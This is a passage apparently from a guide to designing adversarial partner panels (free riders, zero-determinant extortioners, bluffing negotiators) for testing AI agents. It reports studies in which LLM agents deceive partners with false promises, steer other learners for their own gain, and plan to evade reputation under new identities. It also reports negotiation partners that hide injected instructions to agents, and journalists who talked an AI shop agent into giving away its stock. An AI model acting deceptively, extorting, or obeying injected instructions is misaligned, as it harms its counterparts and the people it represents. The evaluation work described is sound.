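When an agent works in a group, a partner can profit without taking anything from it directly. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the multiplier is 1.6, as it is in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Every point contributed produces 1.6 points for the group but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. If the other players contribute everything, the payoffs are:

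| Free riders | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 4 | – | 10 | 40 |

A single free rider gains 22 − 16 = 6. With two free riders, each contributor gets 8, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

Withdrawing a contribution in this game hurts all the other players equally, unlike tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, which can retaliate against the player who defected. If the tested agent responds to one free rider by becoming a second and contributing nothing, its own payoff rises from 12 to 18, but the first free rider and the two honest contributors each lose 4 points. Evaluators should therefore record every player's payoff and include honest contributors in the group.

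### Settings to vary

The number of free riders matters because an agent may tolerate one and react to two. At the extreme, every other player gives nothing, which is the group version of the unconditional defector. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this extreme in a game for six players with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. The tested model played with five scripted partners that never gave anything, so it couldn't reach the target alone, and after six or seven rounds it could deduce from the history that the group would fail. From then on, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed at most 0.2 units a game on average, while Qwen3-235B contributed 12.1 and Grok 4.20 contributed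 11.1. These late contributions were wasted because the target was out of reach, although earlier ones could have been a reasonable way to find out what the partners would do.

In the same game, one late defection could make a group miss its target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached it. When one of them was replaced by Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The defector didn't profit from these failures. Skipping the last contribution leaves it with 22 units instead of 20, but even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe reduces the expected value of those 22 units to 19.8. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which tended to contribute more than their fair share, could make up the shortfall.

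Querying a model for every move is impractical in much larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write their strategies as programs, which allowed groups of hundreds. An evaluator can use this approach to vary the share of free riders more finely, but it tests the program a model writes rather than how the model reacts during play.

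The agent's ability to identify free riders depends on what it can see of the other players' contributions. If it gives 10 points in the four-player game and sees only that the pool contains 30, it cannot tell whether one player gave nothing or the other three gave 7, 7 and 6. In one large experiment, however, more information made things worse for the group.

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 15-round games with five players, one of whom was a leader who could fine the others. In some games, a scripted free rider contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point a round. In groups of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, the free rider reduced group earnings by 15 to 19 per cent, depending on the leader's instructions, when contributions, offers and fines were private, and by 20 to 26 per cent when everyone could see the history. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the loss was 3 to 18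 per cent with a private history and 18 to 24 per cent with a,public one.

Baltaji and Varshney also separated the loss due to the missing contribution from the loss due to the others' reactions. In our four-player game, one missing contribution reduces the group's total from 64 to 58, so any fall below 58 comes from the other players' behaviour. In Baltaji and Varshney's games with a public history, such reactions accounted for more than half of the loss for both models under all three sets of leader instructions. The other members often gave less once they saw a free rider. Because the history revealed contributions, offers and fines together, we can't tell which of these discouraged them. A panel should reveal each kind of information separately.

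Groups also need a way to punish a free rider without hurting everyone else. Suppose each point a player spends on a fine takes 3 points from the free rider. Spending 3 points reduces the free rider's payoff from 22 to 13, less than the 16 it would get by contributing. If the three contributors spend 1 point each, they keep 11 each. If the tested agent spends all 3, it keeps 9, less than if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues use the term second-order free riders for players like the other two contributors, who benefit from the punishment without paying for it. Always cooperate is a second-order free rider, and a panel can include it in groups to see whether the tested agent pays for all the punishment.

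Fines can fail in other ways. In Baltaji and Varshney's games without the scripted free rider, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders whose instructions mentioned only their own payoff fined free riders an average of 7.7 points when offered nothing and 1.8 when offered a payment. Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders did not lower fines in return for payments, but they often fined so heavily that the fines reduced the group's earnings. Evaluators can also remove punishment partway through a test. When *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) did this with simple rule-based agents, cooperation quickly declined.

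Messages can help a free rider. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which players either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that reduces the harvest. Without messages, an agent instructed to deceive earned 3.76 points a round among three well-meaning agents, which earned 2.14 each. With messages, it earned 7.13 and they earned 1.38 each. It had promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so an evaluator measuring only total welfare would have concluded that messages made the group better off.

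This experiment also shows why a panel with a deceptive free rider needs one that isn't told to deceive, for comparison. Without messages, a newcomer with no instruction to deceive earned 4.03 among the same well-meaning agents, slightly more than the deceiver. With messages, it earned 1.50. The deceiver's advantage therefore came from its messages. A small 2025 model played every role, so these figures don't reliably show how much a deceiver could gain from stronger agents.

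Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter, such as a free rider that does well only when the others know when the game will end and can't identify it. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) tested all 36 combinations of anonymous or public contributions, known or unknown endings, three models, and three proportions of scripted partners in groups of ten. Its scripted partners were cooperators, but evaluators could replace them with free riders. With only three runs per combination, however, a design like this can detect only large differences.

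### Partial free riders

A partial free rider contributes something, but less than its share. If it gives *c* of its 10 points in the four-player game while the others give everything, it gains 0.6 × (10 − *c*) and each of the others loses 0.4 × (10 − *c*). If it gives 8, it gains 1.2 points a round, compared with 6 for a total free rider.

A partner that holds back only a little may still earn more over a whole match than one that gives nothing. Suppose the others stop contributing as soon as they see someone give nothing. Over ten rounds, a total free rider gets 22 points once and 10 points nine times, for a total of 112, while full cooperation would have paid it 160. If the others tolerate a partner that gives 8 each round, that partner earns 172. Tests with a panel of only total free riders would therefore wrongly suggest that this group is safe from exploitation.

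Evaluators can also miss partial free riding in the agents they test if they record only whether an agent contributed. In the baseline games of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the cooperation rate was 100 per cent for Claude and 96 per cent for Gemini, but Claude gave an average of only 10 of its 20 tokens and Gemini gave 12. Average contributions, in turn, don't show how an agent's giving varied from round to round. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports contribution rates of about 90 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and about 40 per cent for OpenAI's older o1 and o3 reasoning models. An agent could average 40 per cent by giving 40 per cent of its points every round or by giving everything in two rounds out of five, and its partners might react very differently to each pattern.

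It therefore makes sense to run the partial free rider at several levels, for example giving 9, 7, 5 and 2 points, each held constant throughout a match. The results show how large a shortfall the tested agent accepts before responding, and how much a partner can gain by keeping its shortfall just below that size.

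## Choosing extortioners

An extortioner profits by making it worthwhile for the agent to give in, whereas a partial free rider profits only while the others tolerate what it holds back. The extortioner cooperates just often enough that the agent earns more by cooperating than by refusing, and defects often enough to keep the larger share. In the purchasing agent's threat list, the extortioner is the supplier that delivers on time only after the agent accepts its highest price.

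*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that a simple strategy can force an unfair division in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. A player who remembers only the previous round can impose a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson called strategies that impose such a relation zero-determinant, because a determinant equals zero in one step of their proof. The derivation below follows a simpler proof without determinants from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012).

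### How one player can force the ratio

A player's surplus is its payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Consider an extortioner designed to get twice its partner's surplus. After each round, it calculates a balance by subtracting twice its partner's surplus from its own. A negative balance means that it has received less than it demands, so it becomes less likely to cooperate, while a positive balance makes it more likely to cooperate. Its probability of cooperating in the next round is one eighteenth of the balance, plus 1 if it has just cooperated. In the table, the extortioner's move comes first, so CD means that it cooperated and its partner defected.

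| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Partner's surplus | Balance | Change | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1/9 | 8/9 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −9 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 6 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now follow the probability that the extortioner cooperates from one round to the next. By construction, it changes after each round by one eighteenth of that round's expected balance. If we add up the changes over *N* rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the last probability minus the first, which must lie between −1 and 1. The expected balances of all *N* rounds therefore add up to at most 18 points in either direction, or 18/*N* points a round. As the match gets longer, the average balance approaches zero, and the average payoffs satisfy

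extortioner's payoff − 1 = 2 × (partner's payoff − 1).

The argument never mentions the partner's strategy, so a partner can't escape the relation by being unpredictable or by remembering more of the match.

For any other factor *χ* above 1, the four probabilities are 1 − 2*φ*(*χ* − 1), 1 − *φ*(4*χ* + 1), *φ*(*χ* + 4) and 0. Here *φ* sets how strongly the extortioner reacts to each round. It must be greater than 0 and at most 1/(4*χ* + 1), and the table uses 1/18.

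The same method can force other linear relations between the players' payoffs. A player that cooperates with probability 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes holds its partner's long-run payoff at exactly 2, whatever the partner does. Using this player as a control tests whether the agent cooperates when its choice affects only the other player's payoff.

### The factor-2 extortioner against the reference agents

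Against always cooperate, only CC and DC can occur. If the extortioner cooperates in a share *x* of the rounds, then *x* = (8/9)*x* + (1/3)(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 3/4. The extortioner earns 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 3.5. Its partner averages 2.25.

Tit-for-tat copies the extortioner's moves one round later, so in a long match the two earn the same on average. Equal payoffs can satisfy the extortioner's payoff relation only if both are 1. The extortioner eventually defects, tit-for-tat retaliates, and once both have defected in the same round, neither cooperates again. If both begin by cooperating, they reach mutual defection after about 13 rounds on average. Against always defect, both players also end up with 1.

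No strategy can beat this extortioner in the long run. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) proves that, apart from a few special cases, a player with one round of memory never averages less than its partner if it never cooperates after mutual defection and its probabilities of cooperating after CD and DC add up to at most 1. For this extortioner, the two probabilities add up to 5/6. An evaluator therefore shouldn't expect a good agent to outscore it.

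Evaluators also can't tell from the agent's own payoff whether it handled the extortioner well. Always cooperate earns the most, 2.25, although it is the reference agent that any partner can exploit. Tit-for-tat and always defect earn the same payoff as each other, although only tit-for-tat would cooperate with a fair partner. Before evaluators can choose a better score for this archetype, they have to decide whether they want the agent to yield to the extortioner.

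### Should the agent yield?

If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing to yield cannot change it. Press and Dyson describe such a player as having set its strategy and gone to lunch. The agent earns 2.25 points a round if it yields and fewer if it refuses, so its owner would presumably prefer that it yield. Yielding also raises the two players' combined payoff from 2 to 5.75 points a round.

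The argument changes if the partner can respond, a case Press and Dyson compare to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with less. Refusing lowers the agent's score by 1.25 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.5. If the extortioner gives up and cooperates fully, the agent gets 3 points a round, 0.75 more than it would by yielding. The agent therefore scores more by refusing than by yielding if the extortioner gives up within the first three eighths of the match, or 75 rounds out of 200.

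Other partners may also see the agent yield to an extortioner. The agent loses 0.75 points a round for each fair partner that learns from this and starts to extort it. If two partners do so and all the matches are equally long, the agent loses 1.5 points a round, which is more than the 1.25 it gained by yielding to the first extortioner.

An agent that yields completely also gives the extortioner a reason to demand more. Once the agent always cooperates, the extortioner can earn 5 points a round instead of 3.5 by defecting every time. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund note that extortioners will be tempted to do this. An agent can reduce the risk by yielding only while the extortioner keeps cooperating about as often as before. To test whether an agent does so, an evaluator can add an extortioner that switches to constant defection after 100 rounds.

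Some strategies resist extortion without refusing it altogether, by making the extortioner earn less when it demands more. One such agent cooperates with probability 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move first. By the same derivation, it forces its own shortfall from 3 points to be twice its partner's. Against a factor-2 extortioner, it earns 1.67 and the extortioner earns 2.33. Raising the factor to 3 reduces the extortioner's payoff to 2.2, while lowering it to 1 gives both players 3. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that make extortion backfire "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness and cooperation.

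Not every extortioner will give in when its partner resists. One that receives a bonus for outperforming its partner may accept a low payoff to keep a clear lead. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports human extortioners who held out under such a reward.

A panel can include both a fixed extortioner and one that lowers its factor to 1 after the agent has refused for, say, 20 rounds. The agent can't tell the two apart at the start. A sensible agent might refuse for a while, see whether the demand changes, and then decide whether to give in. An agent that always yields at once will miss the fair deal with the second extortioner, while one that never yields will lose 1.25 points a round to the first.

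### People resist extortion, except from programs they have time to learn

Experiments with people have had conflicting results on whether extortion is profitable. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program. Two programs were extortioners, with factors of 1.5 and 3. The other two were their generous counterparts, which never did better than their partners in the long run and gave partners who cooperated fully an equal share.

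The extortioners earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs. They averaged €0.192 a round with the factor of 3 and €0.208 with the factor of 1.5, while the generous programs averaged €0.237 and €0.235. People cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with an extortioner and 67.7 per cent with a generous partner, although the programs gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated. Against the stronger extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 per cent less often lost about €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. People accepted this loss even though, in theory, always cooperating would have earned them the most.

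Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the comparison between the stronger extortioner and its generous counterpart with 256 students. They varied whether the students knew their partner was a program and whether the match lasted 60 or 500 rounds. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more at both lengths. When they knew, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but the extortioner earned more over 500, averaging 2.94 points a round against the generous program's 2.26.

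Even there, the extortioner averaged slightly less than the 3 points it could have earned from steady mutual cooperation. It led partly because the generous program did poorly, as students defected against that program about a third of the time. But the students were still learning, and in the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13.

The results of the two experiments are consistent if people refuse unfair treatment from other people but treat a program as part of the environment. A language model might make the same distinction. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test with different descriptions of the extortioner, for example calling it a person in one run, calling it a program that can't change its strategy in another, and giving no description in a third. If the agent resists extortion only when told that its partner is a person, testing with a single description would give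 a misleading result.

People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

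Power over the other player helps an extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players who extorted earned 27.1 cents in the treatment that allowed replacement, compared with 22.1 cents for stronger players who didn't. Their weaker partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. If the deployed agent will depend on a dominant partner, the panel should give at least one extortioner a similar advantage, such as the right to replace the agent.

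### Extortion in tournaments and among learning agents

An extortioner wins many matches but scores poorly in a field of fixed strategies. When Stewart and Plotkin reran Axelrod's first tournament in 2012 with some zero-determinant strategies added, the factor-2 extortioner won the second-largest number of matches, behind always defect, but had the second-lowest average score. Wang and Lin attribute the low score to the lack of adaptive opponents, since an extortioner profits when its partner learns to cooperate.

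*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among 204 strategies. The factor-2 extortioner won 85 per cent of its matches but came 200th, with 1.82 points a turn. Both players defected in 65 per cent of its turns. Tit-for-tat never won a match, yet it came 69th, with 2.64 points a turn.

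To find out which strategies behaved like extortioners, the team estimated each player's four cooperation probabilities from its moves in a match, then found the closest set of probabilities that satisfies the extortion equations. The distance between the two sets shows how far the player was from extortion, and the fitted equations give the player's extortion factor. For the factor-2 extortioner, this method recovered a factor of 1.998.

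Several of the highest-scoring strategies, all trained to maximise total score, cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones. An evaluator can also apply the measure to the tested agent, because an agent that extorts weaker partners might otherwise pass the panel with an excellent score. However, the measure needs long matches. In a 20-turn example, the extortioner's probability of cooperating after CD was estimated at 1/5, when the true value was 1/2.

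Learning agents provide the adapting partners that tournaments lack. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against a learner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own payoff. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 points, which leaves 1.59 for the learner.

Learners can also discover extortion without being shown it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that take into account how their partners learn. Facing ordinary learners, these agents became extortioners even when they started out always defecting. Against neural-network learners, they first encouraged their partners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the match. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they became cooperative.

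An agent can be vulnerable to extortion even when its weights are fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an agent that adapted to its partner during a match using only the history in its context. When the researchers froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to force it into unfair cooperation. Language models also adapt to their context, so fixing their weights doesn't guarantee that they will resist extortion.

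Language models can also act as extortioners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), trained models steered other learning models towards outcomes that maximised their own payoff in several repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Extortion can therefore arise from ordinary reward-seeking, which is a good reason to include it even if nobody is known to have programmed it into a commercial agent.

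### Language models against extortioners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models against the two extortioners and two generous programs from the 2014 human experiment. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each program. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with the generous programs than with the extortioners. The difference was 33 points for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 2 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, 7 for Gemma-3-12B and −12 for Llama-3.1-8B, which cooperated more with the extortioners.

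Against extortioners, the three reasoning models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo, mostly ended up near mutual defection. In its written reasoning, Qwen estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate, calculated its expected payoff for the next round alone, and concluded that it should defect. Fairness played little part in this reasoning. A reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total raised Qwen's difference from 53 to 80 points. With the reminder, it cooperated more steadily with generous partners, but its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed quickly.

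Llama was more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Jung and colleagues describe the behaviour of Llama and Gemma as passive compliance that leaves them open to exploitation.

Their main measure assumes that an agent should cooperate less with extortioners. But in a long match, the best response to all four programs is to cooperate every time. An agent that does this gets a difference of zero, and so does an agent that always defects. It is therefore better to report the cooperation rate with each partner separately.

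The extortioners also defected in every first round and never cooperated after mutual defection. An agent that never cooperated would have seen only defections for all 30 rounds, so it could not have learned that yielding would raise its score. The models also knew the exact length of the match, which gave them a reason to defect at the end. The largest model had about 12 billion parameters, so stronger agents may respond quite differently.

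### Factors, match lengths and mistakes

The factor determines how much the agent gains by yielding. If it cooperates in every round, the long-run payoffs are:

| Factor | Agent's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.54 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 4.13 |

An extortioner with a very high factor leaves its partner almost no reason to cooperate, which limits how greedy the extortioner can profitably be. Testing the agent against all four factors shows at which factor it stops giving in. A factor of 1 with *φ* at its largest value gives tit-for-tat, a fair partner for comparison. The generous strategy described above, with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4, is another control, because an agent that mistakes it for an extortioner will refuse a good deal.

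The ten-round match from earlier sections is too short for extortion. The bound of 18/*N* allows the average balance to be off by 1.8 points a round, nearly as much as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a 200-round match, the bound is 0.09. If evaluators can run only short matches, they can use the largest *φ*, which halves the bound for factor 2. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/9, 0, 2/3 and 0, so it always defects after the agent has exploited it. For agents that learn slowly, a few 500-round matches are worth running, since the students in the second human experiment needed that long. The extortioner should always cooperate in the first round, and the agent shouldn't know which round is the last.

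Mistakes weaken the extortioner. The next table gives long-run payoffs against the factor-2 extortioner, first with no mistakes and then with a 5 per cent chance that each player's chosen move is reversed. Each cell shows the agent's payoff followed by the extortioner's.

| Tested agent | No mistakes | 5 per cent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.25, 3.50 | 2.08, 3.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.58, 1.70 |
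| Always defect | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.42, 1.08 |

Against an extortioner, mistakes cut the advantage of always cooperating over always defecting from 1.25 points to 0.66, so an agent loses about half as much by resisting. Mistakes also make the extortioner beatable, because it sometimes cooperates after mutual defection. A panel should include matches without mistakes, where the theory is exact, and matches with roughly the error rate expected in deployment. An agent that seems committed to resisting extortion in noisy matches may only be responding to the smaller reward for giving in.

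### Extortion in groups

A single extortioner has less influence in a group. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, the agent gains 6 points by keeping its 10 points instead of contributing them. The extortioner's whole contribution is worth only 4 points to the agent, so a threat to withdraw it can't make contributing worthwhile.

With two players and the same multiplier, the agent saves only 2 points by not contributing. A partner could then offer to contribute 6 points as long as the agent contributes all 10. The agent would get 12.8 and the partner 16.8, compared with 10 each if neither contributed. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* similarly concludes that the more players there are, the harder it is for one player to enforce an extortionate ratio with a zero-determinant strategy.

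Extortion is easier when the group must reach a target. In the earlier six-player game, everyone starts with 40 units and the group must contribute 120 to avoid a possible catastrophe, so a fair share is 20 each. If one player gives only 10, the other five can make up the difference by giving 22 each, which leaves them with 18 units each and the extortioner with 30. If they insist on giving 20, the group misses its target and they keep their remaining 20 units only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. On average, they therefore do better by giving in whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. An evaluator can vary this risk to see whether the agent yields only when it has good reason to.

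People may want extortioners to represent them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment in which groups voted for representatives who contributed less than others and left those others to make up the shortfall. If owners choose AI agents by similar standards, extortioners could become common without anyone intending harm.

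### Explicit threats in negotiation

Each move of a zero-determinant extortioner looks unremarkable, and Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski point out that the strategy's unfairness appears only in the pattern of many rounds. The extortioner never states a demand, whereas a partner in a negotiation can announce what it wants and what it will do if the agent refuses. Such a threat can work in a single meeting, and the agent may have to respond before it has any evidence that the partner will carry it out.

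Explicit threats can also do more damage than zero-determinant extortion. An agent facing a zero-determinant extortioner can always defect and get at least 1 point a round, so the most it can lose by refusing is the benefit of cooperation. A negotiating partner may be able to leave the agent worse off than if they had never met, for example by withholding goods the agent has already paid for. The panel therefore needs separate partners that make explicit threats.

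Suppose a supplier earns $2,000 on each of a shop's monthly orders. Just before the busiest season, it demands an extra $1,000 and threatens not to deliver if the shop refuses. The shop would lose $8,000 without the goods. If the supplier makes this demand only once, paying is worthwhile when the chance of it carrying out the threat is more than one in eight. That chance may be low, because the supplier would lose its $2,000 profit. But if paying once leads to the same demand every month, the shop will have paid more than $8,000 by the ninth month.

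These considerations suggest three versions of the supplier. One carries out its threat whenever the agent refuses to pay, one never does, and one accepts the payment and returns next month with a larger demand. The second is bluffing, so it overlaps with partners that make false claims about their costs or other offers. The agent should face each version both with and without another supplier available, since an agent with an alternative has much less reason to pay.

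The panel also needs a control partner that gives honest warnings. For example, a supplier with limited stock might say that it will sell to whoever orders first. This can sound like a threat, but the supplier would do the same whatever the agent said, and ordering early is a reasonable response. The agent needs to distinguish warnings from threats, because it will lose useful suppliers if it treats every warning as extortion and will pay anyone who threatens it if it treats every threat as a fact about the market.

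## Choosing bluffing and manipulative negotiators

A supplier that never carries out its threats profits only if the agent believes them. Negotiators can also profit from false beliefs without making threats, for example by inventing a rival offer. Sometimes persistent talk is enough. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock.

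Four negotiating tactics need separate partners, because each tests for a different weakness:

- Lying about its own values or alternatives: the partner overstates its costs or claims a better offer. This catches agents that believe what they can't check.
- Making promises it won't keep: the partner asks for something now in return for something later. This catches agents that pay first without any security.
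- Pressing on emotion or authority: the partner pleads, insults or cites an invented rule. This catches agents that concede for reasons unrelated to the value of the deal.
- Refusing to move: the partner names a price and sticks to it. This catches agents that abandon good deals, and agents that exceed their own limits to get one.

### Why lies and empty promises can work

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and binds nobody. Suppose only sellers with a rival offer said they had one. Buyers would believe them and pay more, so sellers without a rival offer would start to say the same thing. Once every seller says it, buyers learn nothing from it. A lie about a rival offer therefore works only on buyers that trust such statements too much, or that meet enough honest sellers to make trust worthwhile.

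Promises have the same weakness. By the time a seller has to keep its promise, it already has the buyer's money. Unless it would face a penalty or lose future business, it gains as much by breaking the promise as it would if it had never made one.

An agent shouldn't ignore cheap talk altogether. If a tenant cares most about the rent and a landlord about the starting date, both do better by saying so. The agent can also ask for something more reliable than talk, such as a written copy of a rival offer, a deposit or a contract with a penalty. The panel has to make these options available, or an agent can't show that it is careful.

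Emotional pressure and stubbornness don't depend on false information. A begging seller may really be desperate, and a stubborn one needn't say anything. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) illustrate the difference between profiting from words and profiting from offers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer or a seller, then removed the messages so that the two sides saw only each other's offers. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller still got high prices, but in one condition it closed only 2.5 per cent of its deals, compared with 63 per cent when it could talk.

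### One bargain and three buyers

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, and the seller's true minimum is 60. Any price in between benefits both. If they split the gain equally, the price is 80 and each gains 20. But the seller claims that another buyer has offered 90. If this were true, the seller would accept nothing below 90, and an equal split of the remaining 10 would give a price of 95.

Three buyers respond differently to a seller's claim that it has a rival offer. The credulous buyer believes the claim and pays 95. The discounting buyer ignores it and makes a final offer of 80. The third buyer walks away as soon as it hears a claim it can't check. The table shows each side's gain, relative to making no deal with the other, when the seller is bluffing and when the rival offer is real.

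| Buyer | The seller is bluffing | The rival offer is real |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim | Price 95: buyer gains 5, seller gains 35 | Price 95: each gains 5 |
| Discounts the claim | Price 80: each gains 20 | No deal |
| Walks away | No deal | No deal |

Bluffing earns the seller 15 more than telling the truth against the credulous buyer, but nothing extra against the discounting buyer. The buyer that walks away can't lose to a bluff, but it does worse than the credulous buyer in both columns.

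Whether to discount the claim depends on how often such claims are true. If a share *q* of them are true, the discounting buyer gains 20 × (1 − *q*) on average and the credulous buyer gains 5, so discounting is better as long as *q* is below three quarters. If nine sellers in ten are honest, the discounting buyer averages only 2. It also loses nine deals in ten, each of which would have given the two sides a total gain of 10. A panel of only bluffers would not reveal this loss, so the panel also needs a control partner that makes the same claim in the same words and really has the offer.

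Partly believing the claim can be worse than either fully believing it or ignoring it. A buyer that offers 87.5, halfway between 80 and 95, still loses the honest seller and pays the bluffer 7.5 more than necessary. A better policy is to ask for evidence, then pay 95 if the seller produces it and offer 80 if not. This buyer gains 20 from the bluffer and 5 from the honest seller, if the honest seller can prove its claim. Some honest sellers can't because the rival's offer is confidential, so the panel should also include an honest seller without proof.

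The bluffer in the table accepts 80 because it believes the offer is final. If the buyer raises its offer after every refusal, a sensible bluffer will keep refusing. Evaluators can therefore use one bluffer that gives in at the first firm answer and another that holds out for several rounds. They also shouldn't expect an agent to save every honest deal. As Miceli-Barone and colleagues note, economists have proved that when both sides have private information, no bargaining procedure that both would join willingly and follow honestly can, in general, guarantee every worthwhile trade.

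Developers face the same trade-off. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, describes Anthropic's work on norms for agents that negotiate with each other. According to a source familiar with the work, the company wants agents to be sceptical without becoming excessively suspicious.

### Promises that depend on a second deal

Suppose the buyer needs two of these items and would normally pay 80 for each. The seller asks for 90 now and promises to sell the second for 70. If it keeps its promise, the buyer pays the usual total of 160. If it breaks that promise and insists on 80, the buyer pays 10 too much. The buyer could have avoided this by asking for the cheaper item first or by signing one contract for both.

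This partner resembles the betrayer, which cooperates and then defects, but the buyer hears the promise before paying and can ask for security. The control partner makes the same promise and keeps it. The panel should also vary whether the buyer will meet the seller again, since a bad reputation deters only sellers that can't escape it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which buyers could rely only on reputations. The researchers probed language-model sellers for signs of manipulation and detected an intention to return under a new identity at a rate of 63.4 per cent, although nobody had told the sellers to cheat.

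### Scripted bluffers in refunds and sales

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) contains the most thorough test of bluffing partners. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates for a person over matters such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. The agent faces each of 252 situations with seven versions of the partner, including a cooperative control.

The partner opens with a poor offer and, after each rejection, closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current offer and a hidden cap. Four versions make the same concessions as the control and change only the wording, so any difference from the control must come from the words. One invents a legal or policy limit, one sets a false deadline, one asks for private information on a pretext, and one hides instructions to the agent in its message. The other two versions change how the partner bargains. One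 starts very low and concedes slowly, and the other refuses to move. When the refusing partner plays a private buyer or seller, it is bluffing and drops its refusal after two firm rejections.

Liu counted a negotiation as successful if the agent made a deal within the person's limits, or no deal if none was possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing a confidence. Seventeen open-weight models averaged 38 per cent success against the control. False deadlines and invented rules made almost no difference. Success fell by 7 percentage points when the partner conceded slowly from a low offer, by 9 when it refused to move, and by 12 when it used hidden instructions. The models had at most about 120 billion parameters and did little or no extended reasoning, so a stronger agent may have different weaknesses. But the results are a reason not to fill a panel with partners that differ only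 in how pushy they sound.

The models also gave partners information that a bluffer could use. They revealed the person's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model, and the partner then offered exactly that limit and refused to improve on it. Liu measured the damage using a careful rule-based agent that captured 70 per cent of the available gain. Adding one sentence that stated the agent's limit reduced its share to zero. This is a worst case, since real partners may be less ruthless in exploiting what they know.

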